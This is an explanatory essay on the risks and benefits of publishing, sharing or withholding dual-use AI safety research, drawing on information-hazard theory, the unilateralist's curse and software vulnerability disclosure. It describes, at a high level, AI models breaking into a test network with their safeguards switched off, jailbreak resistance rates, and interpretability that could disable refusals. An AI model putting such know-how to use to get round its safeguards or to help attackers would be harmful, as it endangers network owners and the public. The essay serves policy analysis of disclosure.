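# Does keeping dual-use AI safety research secret reduce its risks or move them elsewhere?

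## What is dual-use safety research, and who can be told about it?

Dual-use safety research is meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer, but its results could also help someone cause harm or build more capable AI. Anyone who produces such a result has to decide whom to tell. Researchers in computer security, cryptography and the study of dangerous pathogens faced this problem earlier. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now face it too.

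In late 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested whether AI models could break into a simulated company network without human help. The network, called Zero Energy, had strong security controls and no planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that the network took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, so the figures do not describe what an ordinary customer could do. A setup error also gave the models some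 extra access at the start.

Security staff learn from that result that a network built to good practice may no longer withstand an attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) drew that lesson at once, and its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations that frontier models had changed their risk. Other developers learn what to test for. But attackers learn that such an attack is possible, what it costs, and which models are worth stealing. A fuller report, with every command the models ran, would help both security staff and attackers more. People in the field use the term "offense-defense balance" to describe which group gains most from a piece of knowledge.

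### Two dangers

One danger of such research is misuse. In November 2026 the NCSC described attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that steers an AI model through a break-in. Security teams had designed these tools for red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. The agency attributed the rise in attacks largely to the wide availability of the frameworks, together with illegal resellers of model access and cheap open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). It also said that none of the weaknesses under attack was new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers gained speed, scale and lower cost. These are ordinary computer security tools, not AI safety tools in the narrow sense, but a method for testing an AI model's safeguards could reach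 attackers in the same way.

The other danger is faster progress toward more capable AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "capability externalities" for gains in performance that come with gains in safety. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like the highly rated ones. A safety advance can also speed up progress less directly, by making a system reliable enough to deploy when it wasn't before.

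The two dangers are distinct because they come from different readers. A criminal with a laptop can use a trick for getting round a model's safeguards but can do nothing with a better training method, which would be very useful to a rival laboratory. So a developer that shares a finding only with other developers avoids much of the first danger but gives the finding to the people who create the second.

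Most of the hard cases come from four kinds of work:

- Tests for dangerous abilities, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions ask a model to troubleshoot practical laboratory work with viruses.
- Studies of weaknesses in safeguards, such as the trials in which OpenAI found that its Astra model refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
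- Interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model: a researcher might, for instance, locate the internal activity that produces a refusal, which a developer could then strengthen and an attacker could switch off.
- Training methods that make models follow people's intentions, of which RLHF is the best known.

Sensitivity varies even within one kind of work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so the test's designers made a decision about disclosure when they wrote the questions. The results can still be uncomfortable. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a model scored roughly level with human experts on this test and a companion test on human pathogens, though it did no better than other open-source models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*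 (2025) treats some testing for dangerous abilities as a matter of mutual interest, but adds that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be sensitive to share. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still includes such work in its priorities for cyber misuse, such as retraining openly released models for harm to see what they could then do. If researchers follow that agenda, they will produce more uncomfortable findings.

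The category has no sharp boundary. *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models, given carefully designed prompts, turned constructive published research from many fields into harmful research proposals. The experiment does not establish that anyone could carry out these proposals. Still, if "could help someone cause harm" means any help at all, nearly all research qualifies. The term is useful only for findings that would help substantially, and people will disagree about how much help is substantial.

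### Information hazards

The usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Bostrom (2011), whose *Information Hazards* defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, though that can also do harm. Calling a finding an information hazard does not mean that anyone should hide it. Bostrom catalogued ways that knowledge can hurt, expressly declined to weigh them against the benefits, and remarked that the dangers of ignorance are often greater.

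Part of the catalogue sorts hazards by what is communicated. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard doesn't require specifics. The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes knowing that somebody has succeeded is enough. An attention hazard can arise even when everything is already public, because an adversary has to search through countless ways of doing harm, and a report that singles out the promising ones shortens the search. In the case of Zero Energy, the exact attack steps would be a data hazard, the success rate is an idea hazard, and the headlines add an attention hazard.

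Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, adapted this part of the list to machine learning and added the product hazard, meaning software that a person can use for harm as is. They also considered who benefits from each hazard. A finished product helps people with little skill or only a casual wish to do damage. Data helps people who have some technical ability but no first-rate researchers. Attention helps people who had not realised that the technology could be useful to them.

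The remedies can conflict. Keeping quiet about voice cloning keeps the idea from fraudsters, but telephone companies may not stop callers from faking their numbers without some public alarm. Silence can also backfire because, as Bostrom pointed out, an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may infer that it is valuable.

The second part of Bostrom's catalogue sorts hazards by their effects, and three of them matter here. An enemy hazard is the risk that an opponent grows stronger by learning something. A competitiveness hazard is the same risk from a rival who means no harm but wants to win. A development hazard arises when a field of knowledge advances far enough to make severe accidents or widespread abuse possible, whoever is ahead. Misuse of safety research is mostly an enemy hazard, and its contribution to more capable AI is mostly a development hazard. Competitiveness hazards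 are troublesome because a company can withhold research to protect its competitive position while citing the other two. Partly for this reason, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, wanted established procedures for publication decisions, so that laboratories could not cite misuse as an excuse for keeping their advances to themselves.

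### Publishing, sharing and withholding

A researcher with a sensitive finding has three broad options. Open publication means releasing it to everyone, with enough detail to use it. Trusted sharing means giving it only to chosen parties, such as other developers, outside evaluators or governments. Withholding means keeping it inside the organisation that made it.

In practice people mix the three, often within a single piece of work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief that an association of frontier developers issued in March 2025, shows how. It covers tests of what AI models know about biology, and it divides each test into parts:

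| Who sees it | What they see |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, the general method, the main results, the limitations |
| Trusted networks | Full accounts of how an attack might unfold, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results |
| Those responsible for the model, its evaluators and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

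The bottom row is close to withholding, though a few outsiders get access. The tiers are precautionary, so information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm there. How much is shared also depends on the results. If a test finds that a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, the evaluators may keep most of the detail private and publish little more than an overall risk level. According to the brief, some experts think that a claim that a model *lacks* an ability calls for more openness. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they would give outsiders the most evidence about the least worrying models.

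The three options reflect three ways that any disclosure can vary: how much detail it gives, when it is made, and who receives it. Whittlestone and Ovadya call these content, timing and distribution.

Detail is the easiest to adjust. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can manipulate AI search engines by planting public posts, includes the measurements but leaves out the templates for writing such posts. The reasoning is that defenders need the numbers to set priorities, whereas manipulators can already buy the know-how. Redaction makes the same adjustment after a document is written, by removing parts of it before it becomes public.

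A developer may wait to publish for a fixed period or until somebody else publishes the same thing, or it may release a system in stages, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. In coordinated disclosure, the standard practice for software flaws, the finder first tells those who can repair the flaw, then tells the public after a fixed time or once a repair exists. The Frontier Model Forum borrows this practice for vulnerabilities in AI models, which may be disclosed more widely after a fix or after, say, 12 months.

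Researchers do not always explain which of these adjustments they have made, or why. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) surveys 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Researchers acknowledged that the work was dual-use in 57% of the papers and reported a concrete countermeasure against abuse in 15%. In 43%, they released no code and did not give security as the reason, so a reader cannot tell whether they were being cautious, were short of time, or wanted to protect their work. Whittlestone and Ovadya argued that full openness was never the default in AI research more generally, since few laboratories publish everything needed for a straightforward replication.

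### Reducing risk and moving it

Secrecy reduces risk when it prevents more harm than it causes or allows by another route. It moves risk when the harm still happens, but to other people, at another time or from another cause. Secrecy can do both at once, so the test is its net effect on everyone affected, including people the developer did not consider.

Suppose AISI had kept the Zero Energy result to itself. Some attackers would have been slower to see what these models can do, but companies would also have been slower to strengthen their networks. If the attackers had found out for themselves six months later and met the same weak defences, secrecy would have delayed the harm without preventing any of it. If the NCSC had privately warned the companies and they had used those six months to prepare, the delay would have reduced the harm. Ovadya and Whittlestone defend delay on these grounds.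 They argue that access to a technology is hard to undo once it has spread, so slowing the spread can give people time to build defences.

When secrecy changes the cause of a risk, the change is harder to notice. A finding that developers withhold for fear of misuse might have helped another laboratory make its models safer. If one of those models later does damage, nobody is likely to trace it back to the withheld finding.

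The harm that secrecy fails to prevent has six main places to go:

- Rediscoverers find the same thing independently, and if they are attackers, the secret protects nobody from then on.
- Thieves and leakers carry the finding out of the organisation, perhaps to the very people its owners feared.
- Uninformed defenders, such as hospitals or network operators, fail to prepare for a danger that nobody has told them about.
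- Other developers release models with a flaw that a competitor has already found, or spend months repeating safety work that already exists.
- Insiders gain power from knowing what others do not, and can use secrecy to cover their mistakes or protect their commercial position.
- A public that cannot check the evidence has to take a developer's word that its models are safe.

Rediscovery and theft determine how long a secret lasts. The other four problems do not depend on the secret getting out, and they can be worst when it is kept perfectly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) favours controls on exceptionally dangerous procedures, but lists public-health preparedness and independent safety research among the things that excessive secrecy can obstruct. Most of these problems also affect people outside the organisation that decides to keep the secret. A developer can see the misuse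 it fears but cannot easily count the hospitals that did not prepare or the experiments that other researchers never ran, so its impression that secrecy is working is weak evidence that total risk has fallen.

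## When does publishing a finding help defenders more than attackers?

OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, replying that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders had to be able to study it. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding it back was futile. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) pointed out that OpenAI had also borrowed from computer security when it called its policy "responsible disclosure", a term for handling software flaws. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, but only because software has certain properties. Shevlane and Dafoe listed those properties so that researchers could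 check whether another field, or a single finding, shares them.

### What attackers gain

Publication gives attackers nothing if they would have learned of the finding anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing about it from another attacker. Software flaws are numerous, and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery, so somebody often already knows about a flaw before it is published. According to data in *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), which cover only flaws known to have been exploited, attackers were already exploiting at least half of those from 2025 by the day of disclosure.

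In AI research, many groups could rebuild a model from a detailed paper, but few could have come up with the idea themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging by the most capable attackers. A government's disinformation agency may employ researchers who need no help from published research, while ordinary fraudsters need a great deal.

A finding also helps attackers only if they can use it. Some publications contain everything needed for an attack, while others are useless without a large investment and much more knowledge. Attackers can sometimes use a defensive finding against defenders. The researchers who built Grover, a model that wrote fake news for research, found that articles that got past a detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector trained on many of them. An attacker with access to a free detector can therefore discard every article it would catch.

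An attacker who is skilled enough to use a finding may also be skilled enough to discover it. Publication therefore matters most to people who can apply the finding but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Its width depends on what is published. If only a handful of scientists could have produced an insight, almost every competent attacker is in the zone. If a release includes ready-made attack code, the zone also includes people with very little skill. One AI paper can have several zones, since the insight, the code and the trained weights each help different people. Withholding the code may only delay weaker teams, because a paper without code often prompts other people to write it.

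Secrecy can hurt defenders more than it hurts attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this for the release of AI models, but the arithmetic applies equally to findings. Suppose a group has a constant rate λ per year of obtaining an equivalent by some other route. The probability that it still has no equivalent after t years is e^(−λt), and that is the share of the finding's usefulness that publication adds for that group. In one of the paper's examples, the rate is 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders. After one year, publication has added 0.82 units of capability for the attackers and 0.22 for the defenders, because most defenders would have obtained an equivalent anyway. With the rates swapped, the defenders would gain more. The gain also depends on how useful the capability is to each group. In another example, the attackers find substitutes four times as fast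 as the defenders but still gain slightly more from publication, because the capability is five times as useful to them.

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude the popular argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask instead what decision they would like the whole field to make. If every group publishes because it expects another group to, then all of them publish, and each prediction comes true only because the others reasoned in the same way. Commey, by contrast, counts releases by competitors among the ways that attackers can get hold of a capability. A forecast of harm has to include those releases, because a laboratory that withholds a finding a month before its rival publishes it delays attackers by a month at most. But as a rule for the whole field, the argument from rivals would justify publishing almost anything.

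### Whether a repair exists and can spread

Defenders gain from publication if it tells them something new, if more people then work on a solution, and if a solution exists. These conditions are often easy to meet for software, because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch fixes the flaw completely, and millions of computers install it automatically.

Publishing a flaw helps defenders less when the flaw is hard to fix, as it was with locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which are useful, and change the locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher, who came from computer security, irresponsible. Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case, since a blueprint for a uranium enrichment centrifuge does not help anyone build a better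 bunker. Some pathogens also lack a ready countermeasure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often resembles a flaw in physical locks more than a software bug, because it exploits the way people live and is hard to fix. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, which no programmer can patch. A detector might help, but a telephone company would have to monitor calls to use it, and would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

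That conclusion fits fake voices and fake news better than it fits safety research as a whole. If a researcher finds a way around the safeguards of one company's chatbot, the company may be able to block it for all users at once. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) treats the balance as unsettled for AI agents that do research by themselves, because the same system can speed up both defensive and offensive work and no public benchmark compares the two.

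### Repeated attacks and reluctant owners

How long a secret lasts depends partly on how often attackers can try. The legal scholar Peter Swire emphasised this in a 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises. He wanted to reconcile the programmers' slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the military's slogan that loose lips sink ships. A hidden defence works best against a first attack. Soldiers who walk into a concealed minefield get few chances to learn from it, whereas a hacker can easily probe a firewall again and again. A public chatbot can also be probed repeatedly, so secrecy about its safeguards is unlikely to last.

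Swire also considered how defenders are organised. A military commander knows who the defenders are and can order them to change their methods, so disclosure adds little. It does more good when defence depends on many strangers whom nobody can reach privately or command. Swire compares how much disclosure helps each side. In the open-source case it helps mainly defenders, and in the military case mainly attackers. It can also help neither much, because everyone already knows, or help both a great deal, as in most of the hard cases in AI safety.

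Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, studied what governments should reveal about possible targets for terrorists, and were more favourable to openness than Shevlane and Dafoe. In Shapiro and Siegel's model, terrorists search for weak points to attack while the government searches for the same points to protect. Releasing general information speeds up both searches, and is worthwhile if the defenders are sufficiently better at using it. Shapiro and Siegel expected them to be, since a whole society has many more analysts than a small underground group. For instance, two academics used published data on fingerprint readers to show that known terrorists could get through US border checks by degrading their prints. They also found a remedy that works even if the terrorists know about it, which is to scan more fingers when the prints are poor.

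Defenders' advantage in brainpower is less certain now that a small group of attackers can rent an AI model to search for them, though defenders can rent the same model. Shapiro and Siegel accepted that if terrorists were much better at searching, any release of general information would do harm.

Their argument for publishing known weaknesses rests on the pressure that publicity puts on owners, which Shevlane and Dafoe do not list as a factor. Even when a repair is available, owners may not make it until the public knows that it is needed. A chemical company whose plant is attacked pays to rebuild it but rarely pays the full cost of the harm to its neighbours, so it spends too little on protection. American power companies kept no spares for certain large transformers, which can take months to replace, and began to stockpile them seriously only after many articles had drawn attention to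 the problem.

Openness can also move risk elsewhere. If publicity leads to better defences at one site, terrorists may instead attack another site that the government values more, so an official who adds up the benefits site by site will overestimate the total.

Shapiro and Siegel doubted that trusted sharing could replace openness, because officials often do not know which experts they need. The managers of the fingerprint programme had never thought of the trick with degraded prints, so they had no reason to consult anyone about it. Shapiro and Siegel also surveyed 186 homeland security officials who had graduated from one training centre. Sixty percent thought that changes in information control since 2000 had either made no difference to safety or reduced it, and 40% gave "a lot" of weight to political backlash when deciding what to share. These answers are opinions rather than measurements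 of safety, but they suggest that officials sometimes keep secrets to protect themselves.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful researchers will sometimes misjudge whether publishing helps defenders more than attackers. If several groups hold the same dangerous code and decide separately, one mistaken release makes it public, even if every other group withholds it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* found that half of the papers it surveyed on AI hacking agents came with source code or prompts. Most of the researchers who released material seem to have known of the danger, since 70% of their papers acknowledged dual use, compared with 44% of the others.

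Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the resulting bias. Suppose that several groups hold the same finding and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group estimates the value of publishing, with some random error, and publishes if its estimate is positive. The finding stays secret only if every group judges correctly, so the most optimistic group decides for all of them. If each group has a probability p of getting it wrong, the probability that at least one of N groups publishes is

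1 − (1 − p)^N.

In the main illustration, the net harm of publishing equals one standard deviation of the groups' errors in estimating it, so each group has about a 16% chance of publishing. The chance that at least one group publishes is about 50% with four groups and 82% with ten, even though none of them is selfish or reckless.

The groups could compare their reasoning before anyone acts, although that discussion may itself disclose the dangerous information. They could also hold themselves to a stricter standard. In one version of the model with two groups, each should publish only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds about half a standard deviation. With four groups, the threshold rises to a full standard deviation. The groups could also leave the decision to an institution or a majority vote. A group that cannot talk to the others can imagine how they would vote, which is close to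 Shevlane and Dafoe's approach of asking what the whole field should decide.

A group rule can also suppress too much. If any one group can block publication, the most pessimistic group decides for everyone, and the same arithmetic applies in reverse. Four groups that each had a veto would block a finding about half the time, even when publishing it would do one standard deviation of good.

Majority votes have a different problem, which is that they can block disclosures that would do good. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, adds Galileo and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the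 wish to fit in already hold people back, so another rule favouring conformity would slow progress everywhere.

Famous dissenters are poor evidence of how often dissent turns out well, since people may remember the successes better than the failures. The reply also accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution, and much of the argument about dual-use research concerns that kind of danger. Ellsberg's case is harder to dismiss because, as a commenter on the reply pointed out, many of those who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. A vote among frontier developers on whether to publish evidence against their own models would have the same conflict of interest. Bostrom and colleagues discuss giving a vote to everyone the decision affects, but those people could hardly vote on a secret without learning at least part of it.

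The unilateralist's curse matters more in some cases than in others. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) says a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where society has no such protection, and puts future AI in all three categories. Publication also has no later stage at which somebody could stop a mistake, because nobody can recall a published finding.

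### A worked example

In this invented example, a researcher finds a flaw in a widely used system. If the researcher publishes it, 100 attackers each do $10,000 of harm a month for the two months it takes to repair the flaw. The total harm is 100 × $10,000 × 2 = $2 million.

Suppose instead that the researcher withholds the flaw for 24 months, and nobody repairs it. Only ten attackers are skilled enough to rediscover it. Each does so at a constant monthly rate r, so the probability that a given attacker finds it within the 24 months is 1 − e^(−24r). Since no one is looking out for the attack, each attacker who succeeds does $50,000 of harm a month for 12 months before anyone notices and stops it. If all ten succeed, the harm is 10 × $50,000 × 12 = $6 million. The expected harm is therefore

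$6 million × (1 − e^(−24r)).

Withholding and publishing are equally harmful when the expected harm from withholding is $2 million, which happens when 1 − e^(−24r) = 1/3. Solving for r, the rate at which attackers rediscover the flaw, gives ln(1.5)/24, or about 1.7% a month. If attackers rediscover it faster than that, publishing does less harm than withholding, which is why measured rediscovery rates for software flaws matter.

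The break-even rate depends heavily on how long the repair takes. Every month of delay after publication costs another $1 million. If the repair takes four months instead of two, the break-even rate rises to 4.6% a month, and if it takes longer than six, withholding is better at any rate of rediscovery. If the flaw is never repaired, publication costs $24 million over the two years. Withholding costs at most $6 million, or $12 million if the ten attackers carry on for the full 24 months, so it is still cheaper however quickly they rediscover the flaw.

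With trusted sharing, the researcher tells only the people who can repair the flaw. Suppose the ten skilled attackers learn of it through leaks or rediscovery at a rate of 5% a month. The probability that they learn of it during the two-month repair is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. Even if they had the flaw from the first day, they could do at most 10 × $50,000 × 2 = $1 million of harm before the repair, so the expected harm is at most about $95,000.

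| Option | If a repair takes two months | If no repair is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | $2 million | $24 million |
| Withhold, with rediscovery at 1% a month | $1.3 million | $1.3 million |
| Withhold, with rediscovery at 5% a month | $4.2 million | $4.2 million |
| Share with repairers, with leaks and rediscovery at 5% a month combined | At most $95,000 | $4.2 million |

Trusted sharing does so well here only because the repair reaches everyone. If a fifth of the systems never received it, and the attackers could go on exploiting those, the expected harm over 24 months would be about $0.9 million, nearly ten times as much. The repairers also have to be quick. Commey calculates the probability that chosen defenders put protection in place before attackers obtain the same capability and before a private head start of τ years runs out. If the defenders deploy at rate μ per year and the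 attackers acquire the capability at rate λ, it is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast attackers (λ = 4), a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and a longer one would hardly raise that figure.

Commey also derives a break-even rate for releasing AI models, but finds that sometimes there isn't one. Severe misuse by casual attackers can make restriction the better choice at every rate, just as the lack of a repair does in the invented example. When Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, each policy was best under some of them. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when the assumptions varied over narrow ranges and in 32.3% when they varied over wide ones. Models like these are useful for identifying which numbers matter, but the numbers themselves have to come from elsewhere.

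The invented example also treats the repair as the only benefit of publication, so it omits the harm secrecy does by slowing down other researchers. For a finding about how to make AI models follow instructions, that harm could be larger than all the harm from misuse.

The example also leaves out the power that insiders gain, and its result is the same whether a company withholds the flaw for security or for commercial advantage. Swire later treated these two motives separately in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*.

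In the example, the researcher is also always right. In practice, the flaw may be less serious than it looks, or the repair may not work, and outsiders who cannot see the evidence cannot correct the mistake. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers share sensitive material with vetted outsiders who try to reproduce the result, or at least register that they are withholding something and why, and release it once the risk has fallen. Either step would preserve some outside checking but somewhat increase the risk of leaks.

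Finally, the calculation averages harms, which is unsuitable when some of them are extremely large. A one-in-a-million chance of a $6 trillion catastrophe has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $6 million, but only the smaller loss could be repaid, for example by an insurer. A few years of data on rediscovery would also be almost no help in estimating how likely the catastrophe was. For a finding that might contribute to a pandemic, a break-even rate is much less useful than a good reason to think the worst outcome is impossible.

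## What happens when software flaws are disclosed or kept secret?

Software is a good source of data because people have argued about its flaws for decades and kept records. Those who find flaws handle them in three main ways. Under full disclosure, the finder tells everyone at once, whether or not a repair exists. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor (the company or project that maintains the software) before telling the public. Governments that stockpile flaws tell nobody, because they want to use them to break into other people's computers. A flaw that attackers can use before the public knows about it is called a zero-day.

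### How a 90-day deadline works

Coordinated disclosure used to have no deadline. The vendor chose when to make a flaw public, on the theory that publishing before a fix exists only exposes users. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software from Google and other companies, recalled working this way for over a decade. Many vendors took more than six months to release a fix, and some never did. Software vendors, like Shapiro and Siegel's chemical company, suffer only part of the harm from an attack.

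Project Zero now gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If a vendor releases a fix in that time, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes the details anyway, unless the vendor commits to releasing a fix within another 14 days, in which case the details come out by day 120. When attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor gets only seven days.

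By July 2025, vendors had met Project Zero's deadline for 95.5% of 2,131 flaws. Since February 2015, when a 14-day grace period began, they had fixed 1,629 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period, and Project Zero had published 60 with no fix available. It also saw one vendor respond 40% faster over seven years and another double the frequency of its security updates. Some of that speed may have come from delaying fixes for other people's reports, since Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors handle its reports ahead of those that carry no deadline.

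The length of the deadline matters because a hurried vendor may write a bad patch. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models the protected period as something a public body can adjust to influence the speed and quality of the repair. Project Zero has extended its deadline only ten times. The longest extension, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that were unusually hard to repair.

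Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that a break-in usually requires a chain of several flaws, that its report describes only one, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have used a different flaw. On this argument, very few attackers are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone, where they are skilled enough to use the report but not skilled enough to manage without it. The team is more worried about sharing reports privately with trusted parties. It normally refuses to pass reports to other organisations that the flaw affects, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

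Those organisations may have good reason to want the information. A phone contains chips and drivers from other companies, and when a chip maker repairs a flaw, the phone maker still has to build the repair into its own update. Willis (2025), announcing a change in Project Zero's policy, called the delay between the two the "upstream patch gap". Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now announces which vendor received the report, which product it concerns and when the 90 days run out, so a phone maker can ask the chip maker what is coming. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of these announcements, was still in use in November 2026 and listed reports that Apple had received on 30 October, with deadlines of 28 January.

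Willis argued that the announcements would not help attackers, because they contain no technical details and everyone knows that complex software has flaws. That view was reasonable when a person might have had to search a large program for weeks to find the flaw, but it is weaker if a machine can do the searching.

### How vendors and attackers respond

Project Zero's figures have no comparison group, so we can't tell from them how fast the same vendors would have moved without a deadline. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang compared flaws that the public knew about with flaws that only the vendor knew about. They estimated that public disclosure raised the chance of a patch appearing at any given moment nearly two and a half times.

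The Shape of Code (2016), a software blog, plotted how long flaws in the researchers' raw data from 2001 to 2003 went without a patch. Vendors did not patch the publicly disclosed ones sooner. This result and the researchers' estimate can both be right, because vendors may fix the most severe flaws first and finders may prefer to report those privately. A plain comparison therefore mixes the effect of publicity with differences between the flaws. The researchers used a statistical model to separate the two, and the size of their estimate depends on that model.

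Attackers also respond to disclosure. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004), in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, found that instant disclosure brought quick patches but also more frequent attacks. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, measured the increase on real computers, using records from 11 million machines that ran Symantec's security software. They listed the malicious files known to exploit each of a set of public flaws, then searched old download records for the first appearance of each file. If a file had appeared on a computer before the flaw was public, attackers had used it in a zero-day attack.

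They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which had not previously been known as zero-days. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and in one case for 30 months. For the earliest flaws the true period may be longer, because the records did not go back far enough. Fifteen of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines, but the Conficker worm infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months without being detected.

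After disclosure, the number of attacks on these flaws rose by a factor of up to 100,000. This is the strongest figure in the case against publishing, but it measures attacks rather than damage. Before disclosure, a few attackers chose their victims, who had no patch or antivirus signature to protect them. Many more attackers reused the same code afterwards, but against people who could defend themselves. Attackers also had all 18 flaws before disclosure, so the study doesn't show what happens when a researcher publishes a flaw that no attacker has found.

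How long attackers can do damage with a disclosed flaw depends on how quickly people install patches. Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) reports official findings that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after disclosure, and that it becomes less useful to them as owners patch or replace their systems.

### Is it worth looking for flaws at all?

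In the early 2000s the security researcher Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, turned this slow patching into an argument against the whole enterprise. Let C_pub be the harm that attackers do after disclosure, while people are still installing the patch. Let C_priv be the extra harm that an attacker does by exploiting the flaw in secret first, and p the probability that an attacker rediscovers a flaw the researcher keeps quiet about. Disclosure costs C_pub for certain. Silence costs nothing if nobody rediscovers the flaw, and C_priv + C_pub if an attacker does, since somebody eventually notices the attacks and the flaw becomes public anyway. Disclosure therefore reduces harm only if

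p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

p has to exceed 91% if secret attacks do a tenth as much harm as public ones, but only 25% if they do three times as much.

To estimate p, Rescorla asked whether researchers were using up the supply of flaws. Two people searching a program will often find the same flaw if it contains few, but almost never if the supply is practically endless. If there are few flaws, finds should also become rarer as the program ages. Rescorla found no reliable decline in finds in a public database of flaws reported from 1997 to 2002. Even the reading most favourable to disclosure gave flaws a half-life of about 2.5 years, and the data were also consistent with no decline.

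Rescorla then supposed that attackers eventually rediscover every flaw. Keeping a flaw secret would still postpone the harm, and economists usually count a later loss as smaller than an immediate one. With a discount rate of 3% a year, disclosure would be better only if secret exploitation made the total harm at least about 12% worse. Rescorla thought this unlikely because victims would soon notice the exploitation.

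The argument has limits, several of which Rescorla pointed out. The data were poor, and the conclusion applied only to routine new examples of familiar kinds of flaw. Faster patching would weaken the conclusion by lowering C_pub. Rescorla also left out the pressure that publicity puts on vendors, for lack of good evidence. Bilge and Dumitras later found that small, targeted attacks went undetected for most of a year on average, which undermines the idea that victims soon notice, at least for attacks of that kind.

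Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, tested the claim about supply on better data. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security and make every change public, and traced 140 flaws by hand to the version that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already in the first version studied. The rate at which people reported those old flaws fell over seven and a half years. The statistical evidence for the decline was strong, but the decline was slow. The median lifetime of an old flaw was at least 2.6 years, close to Rescorla's best case.

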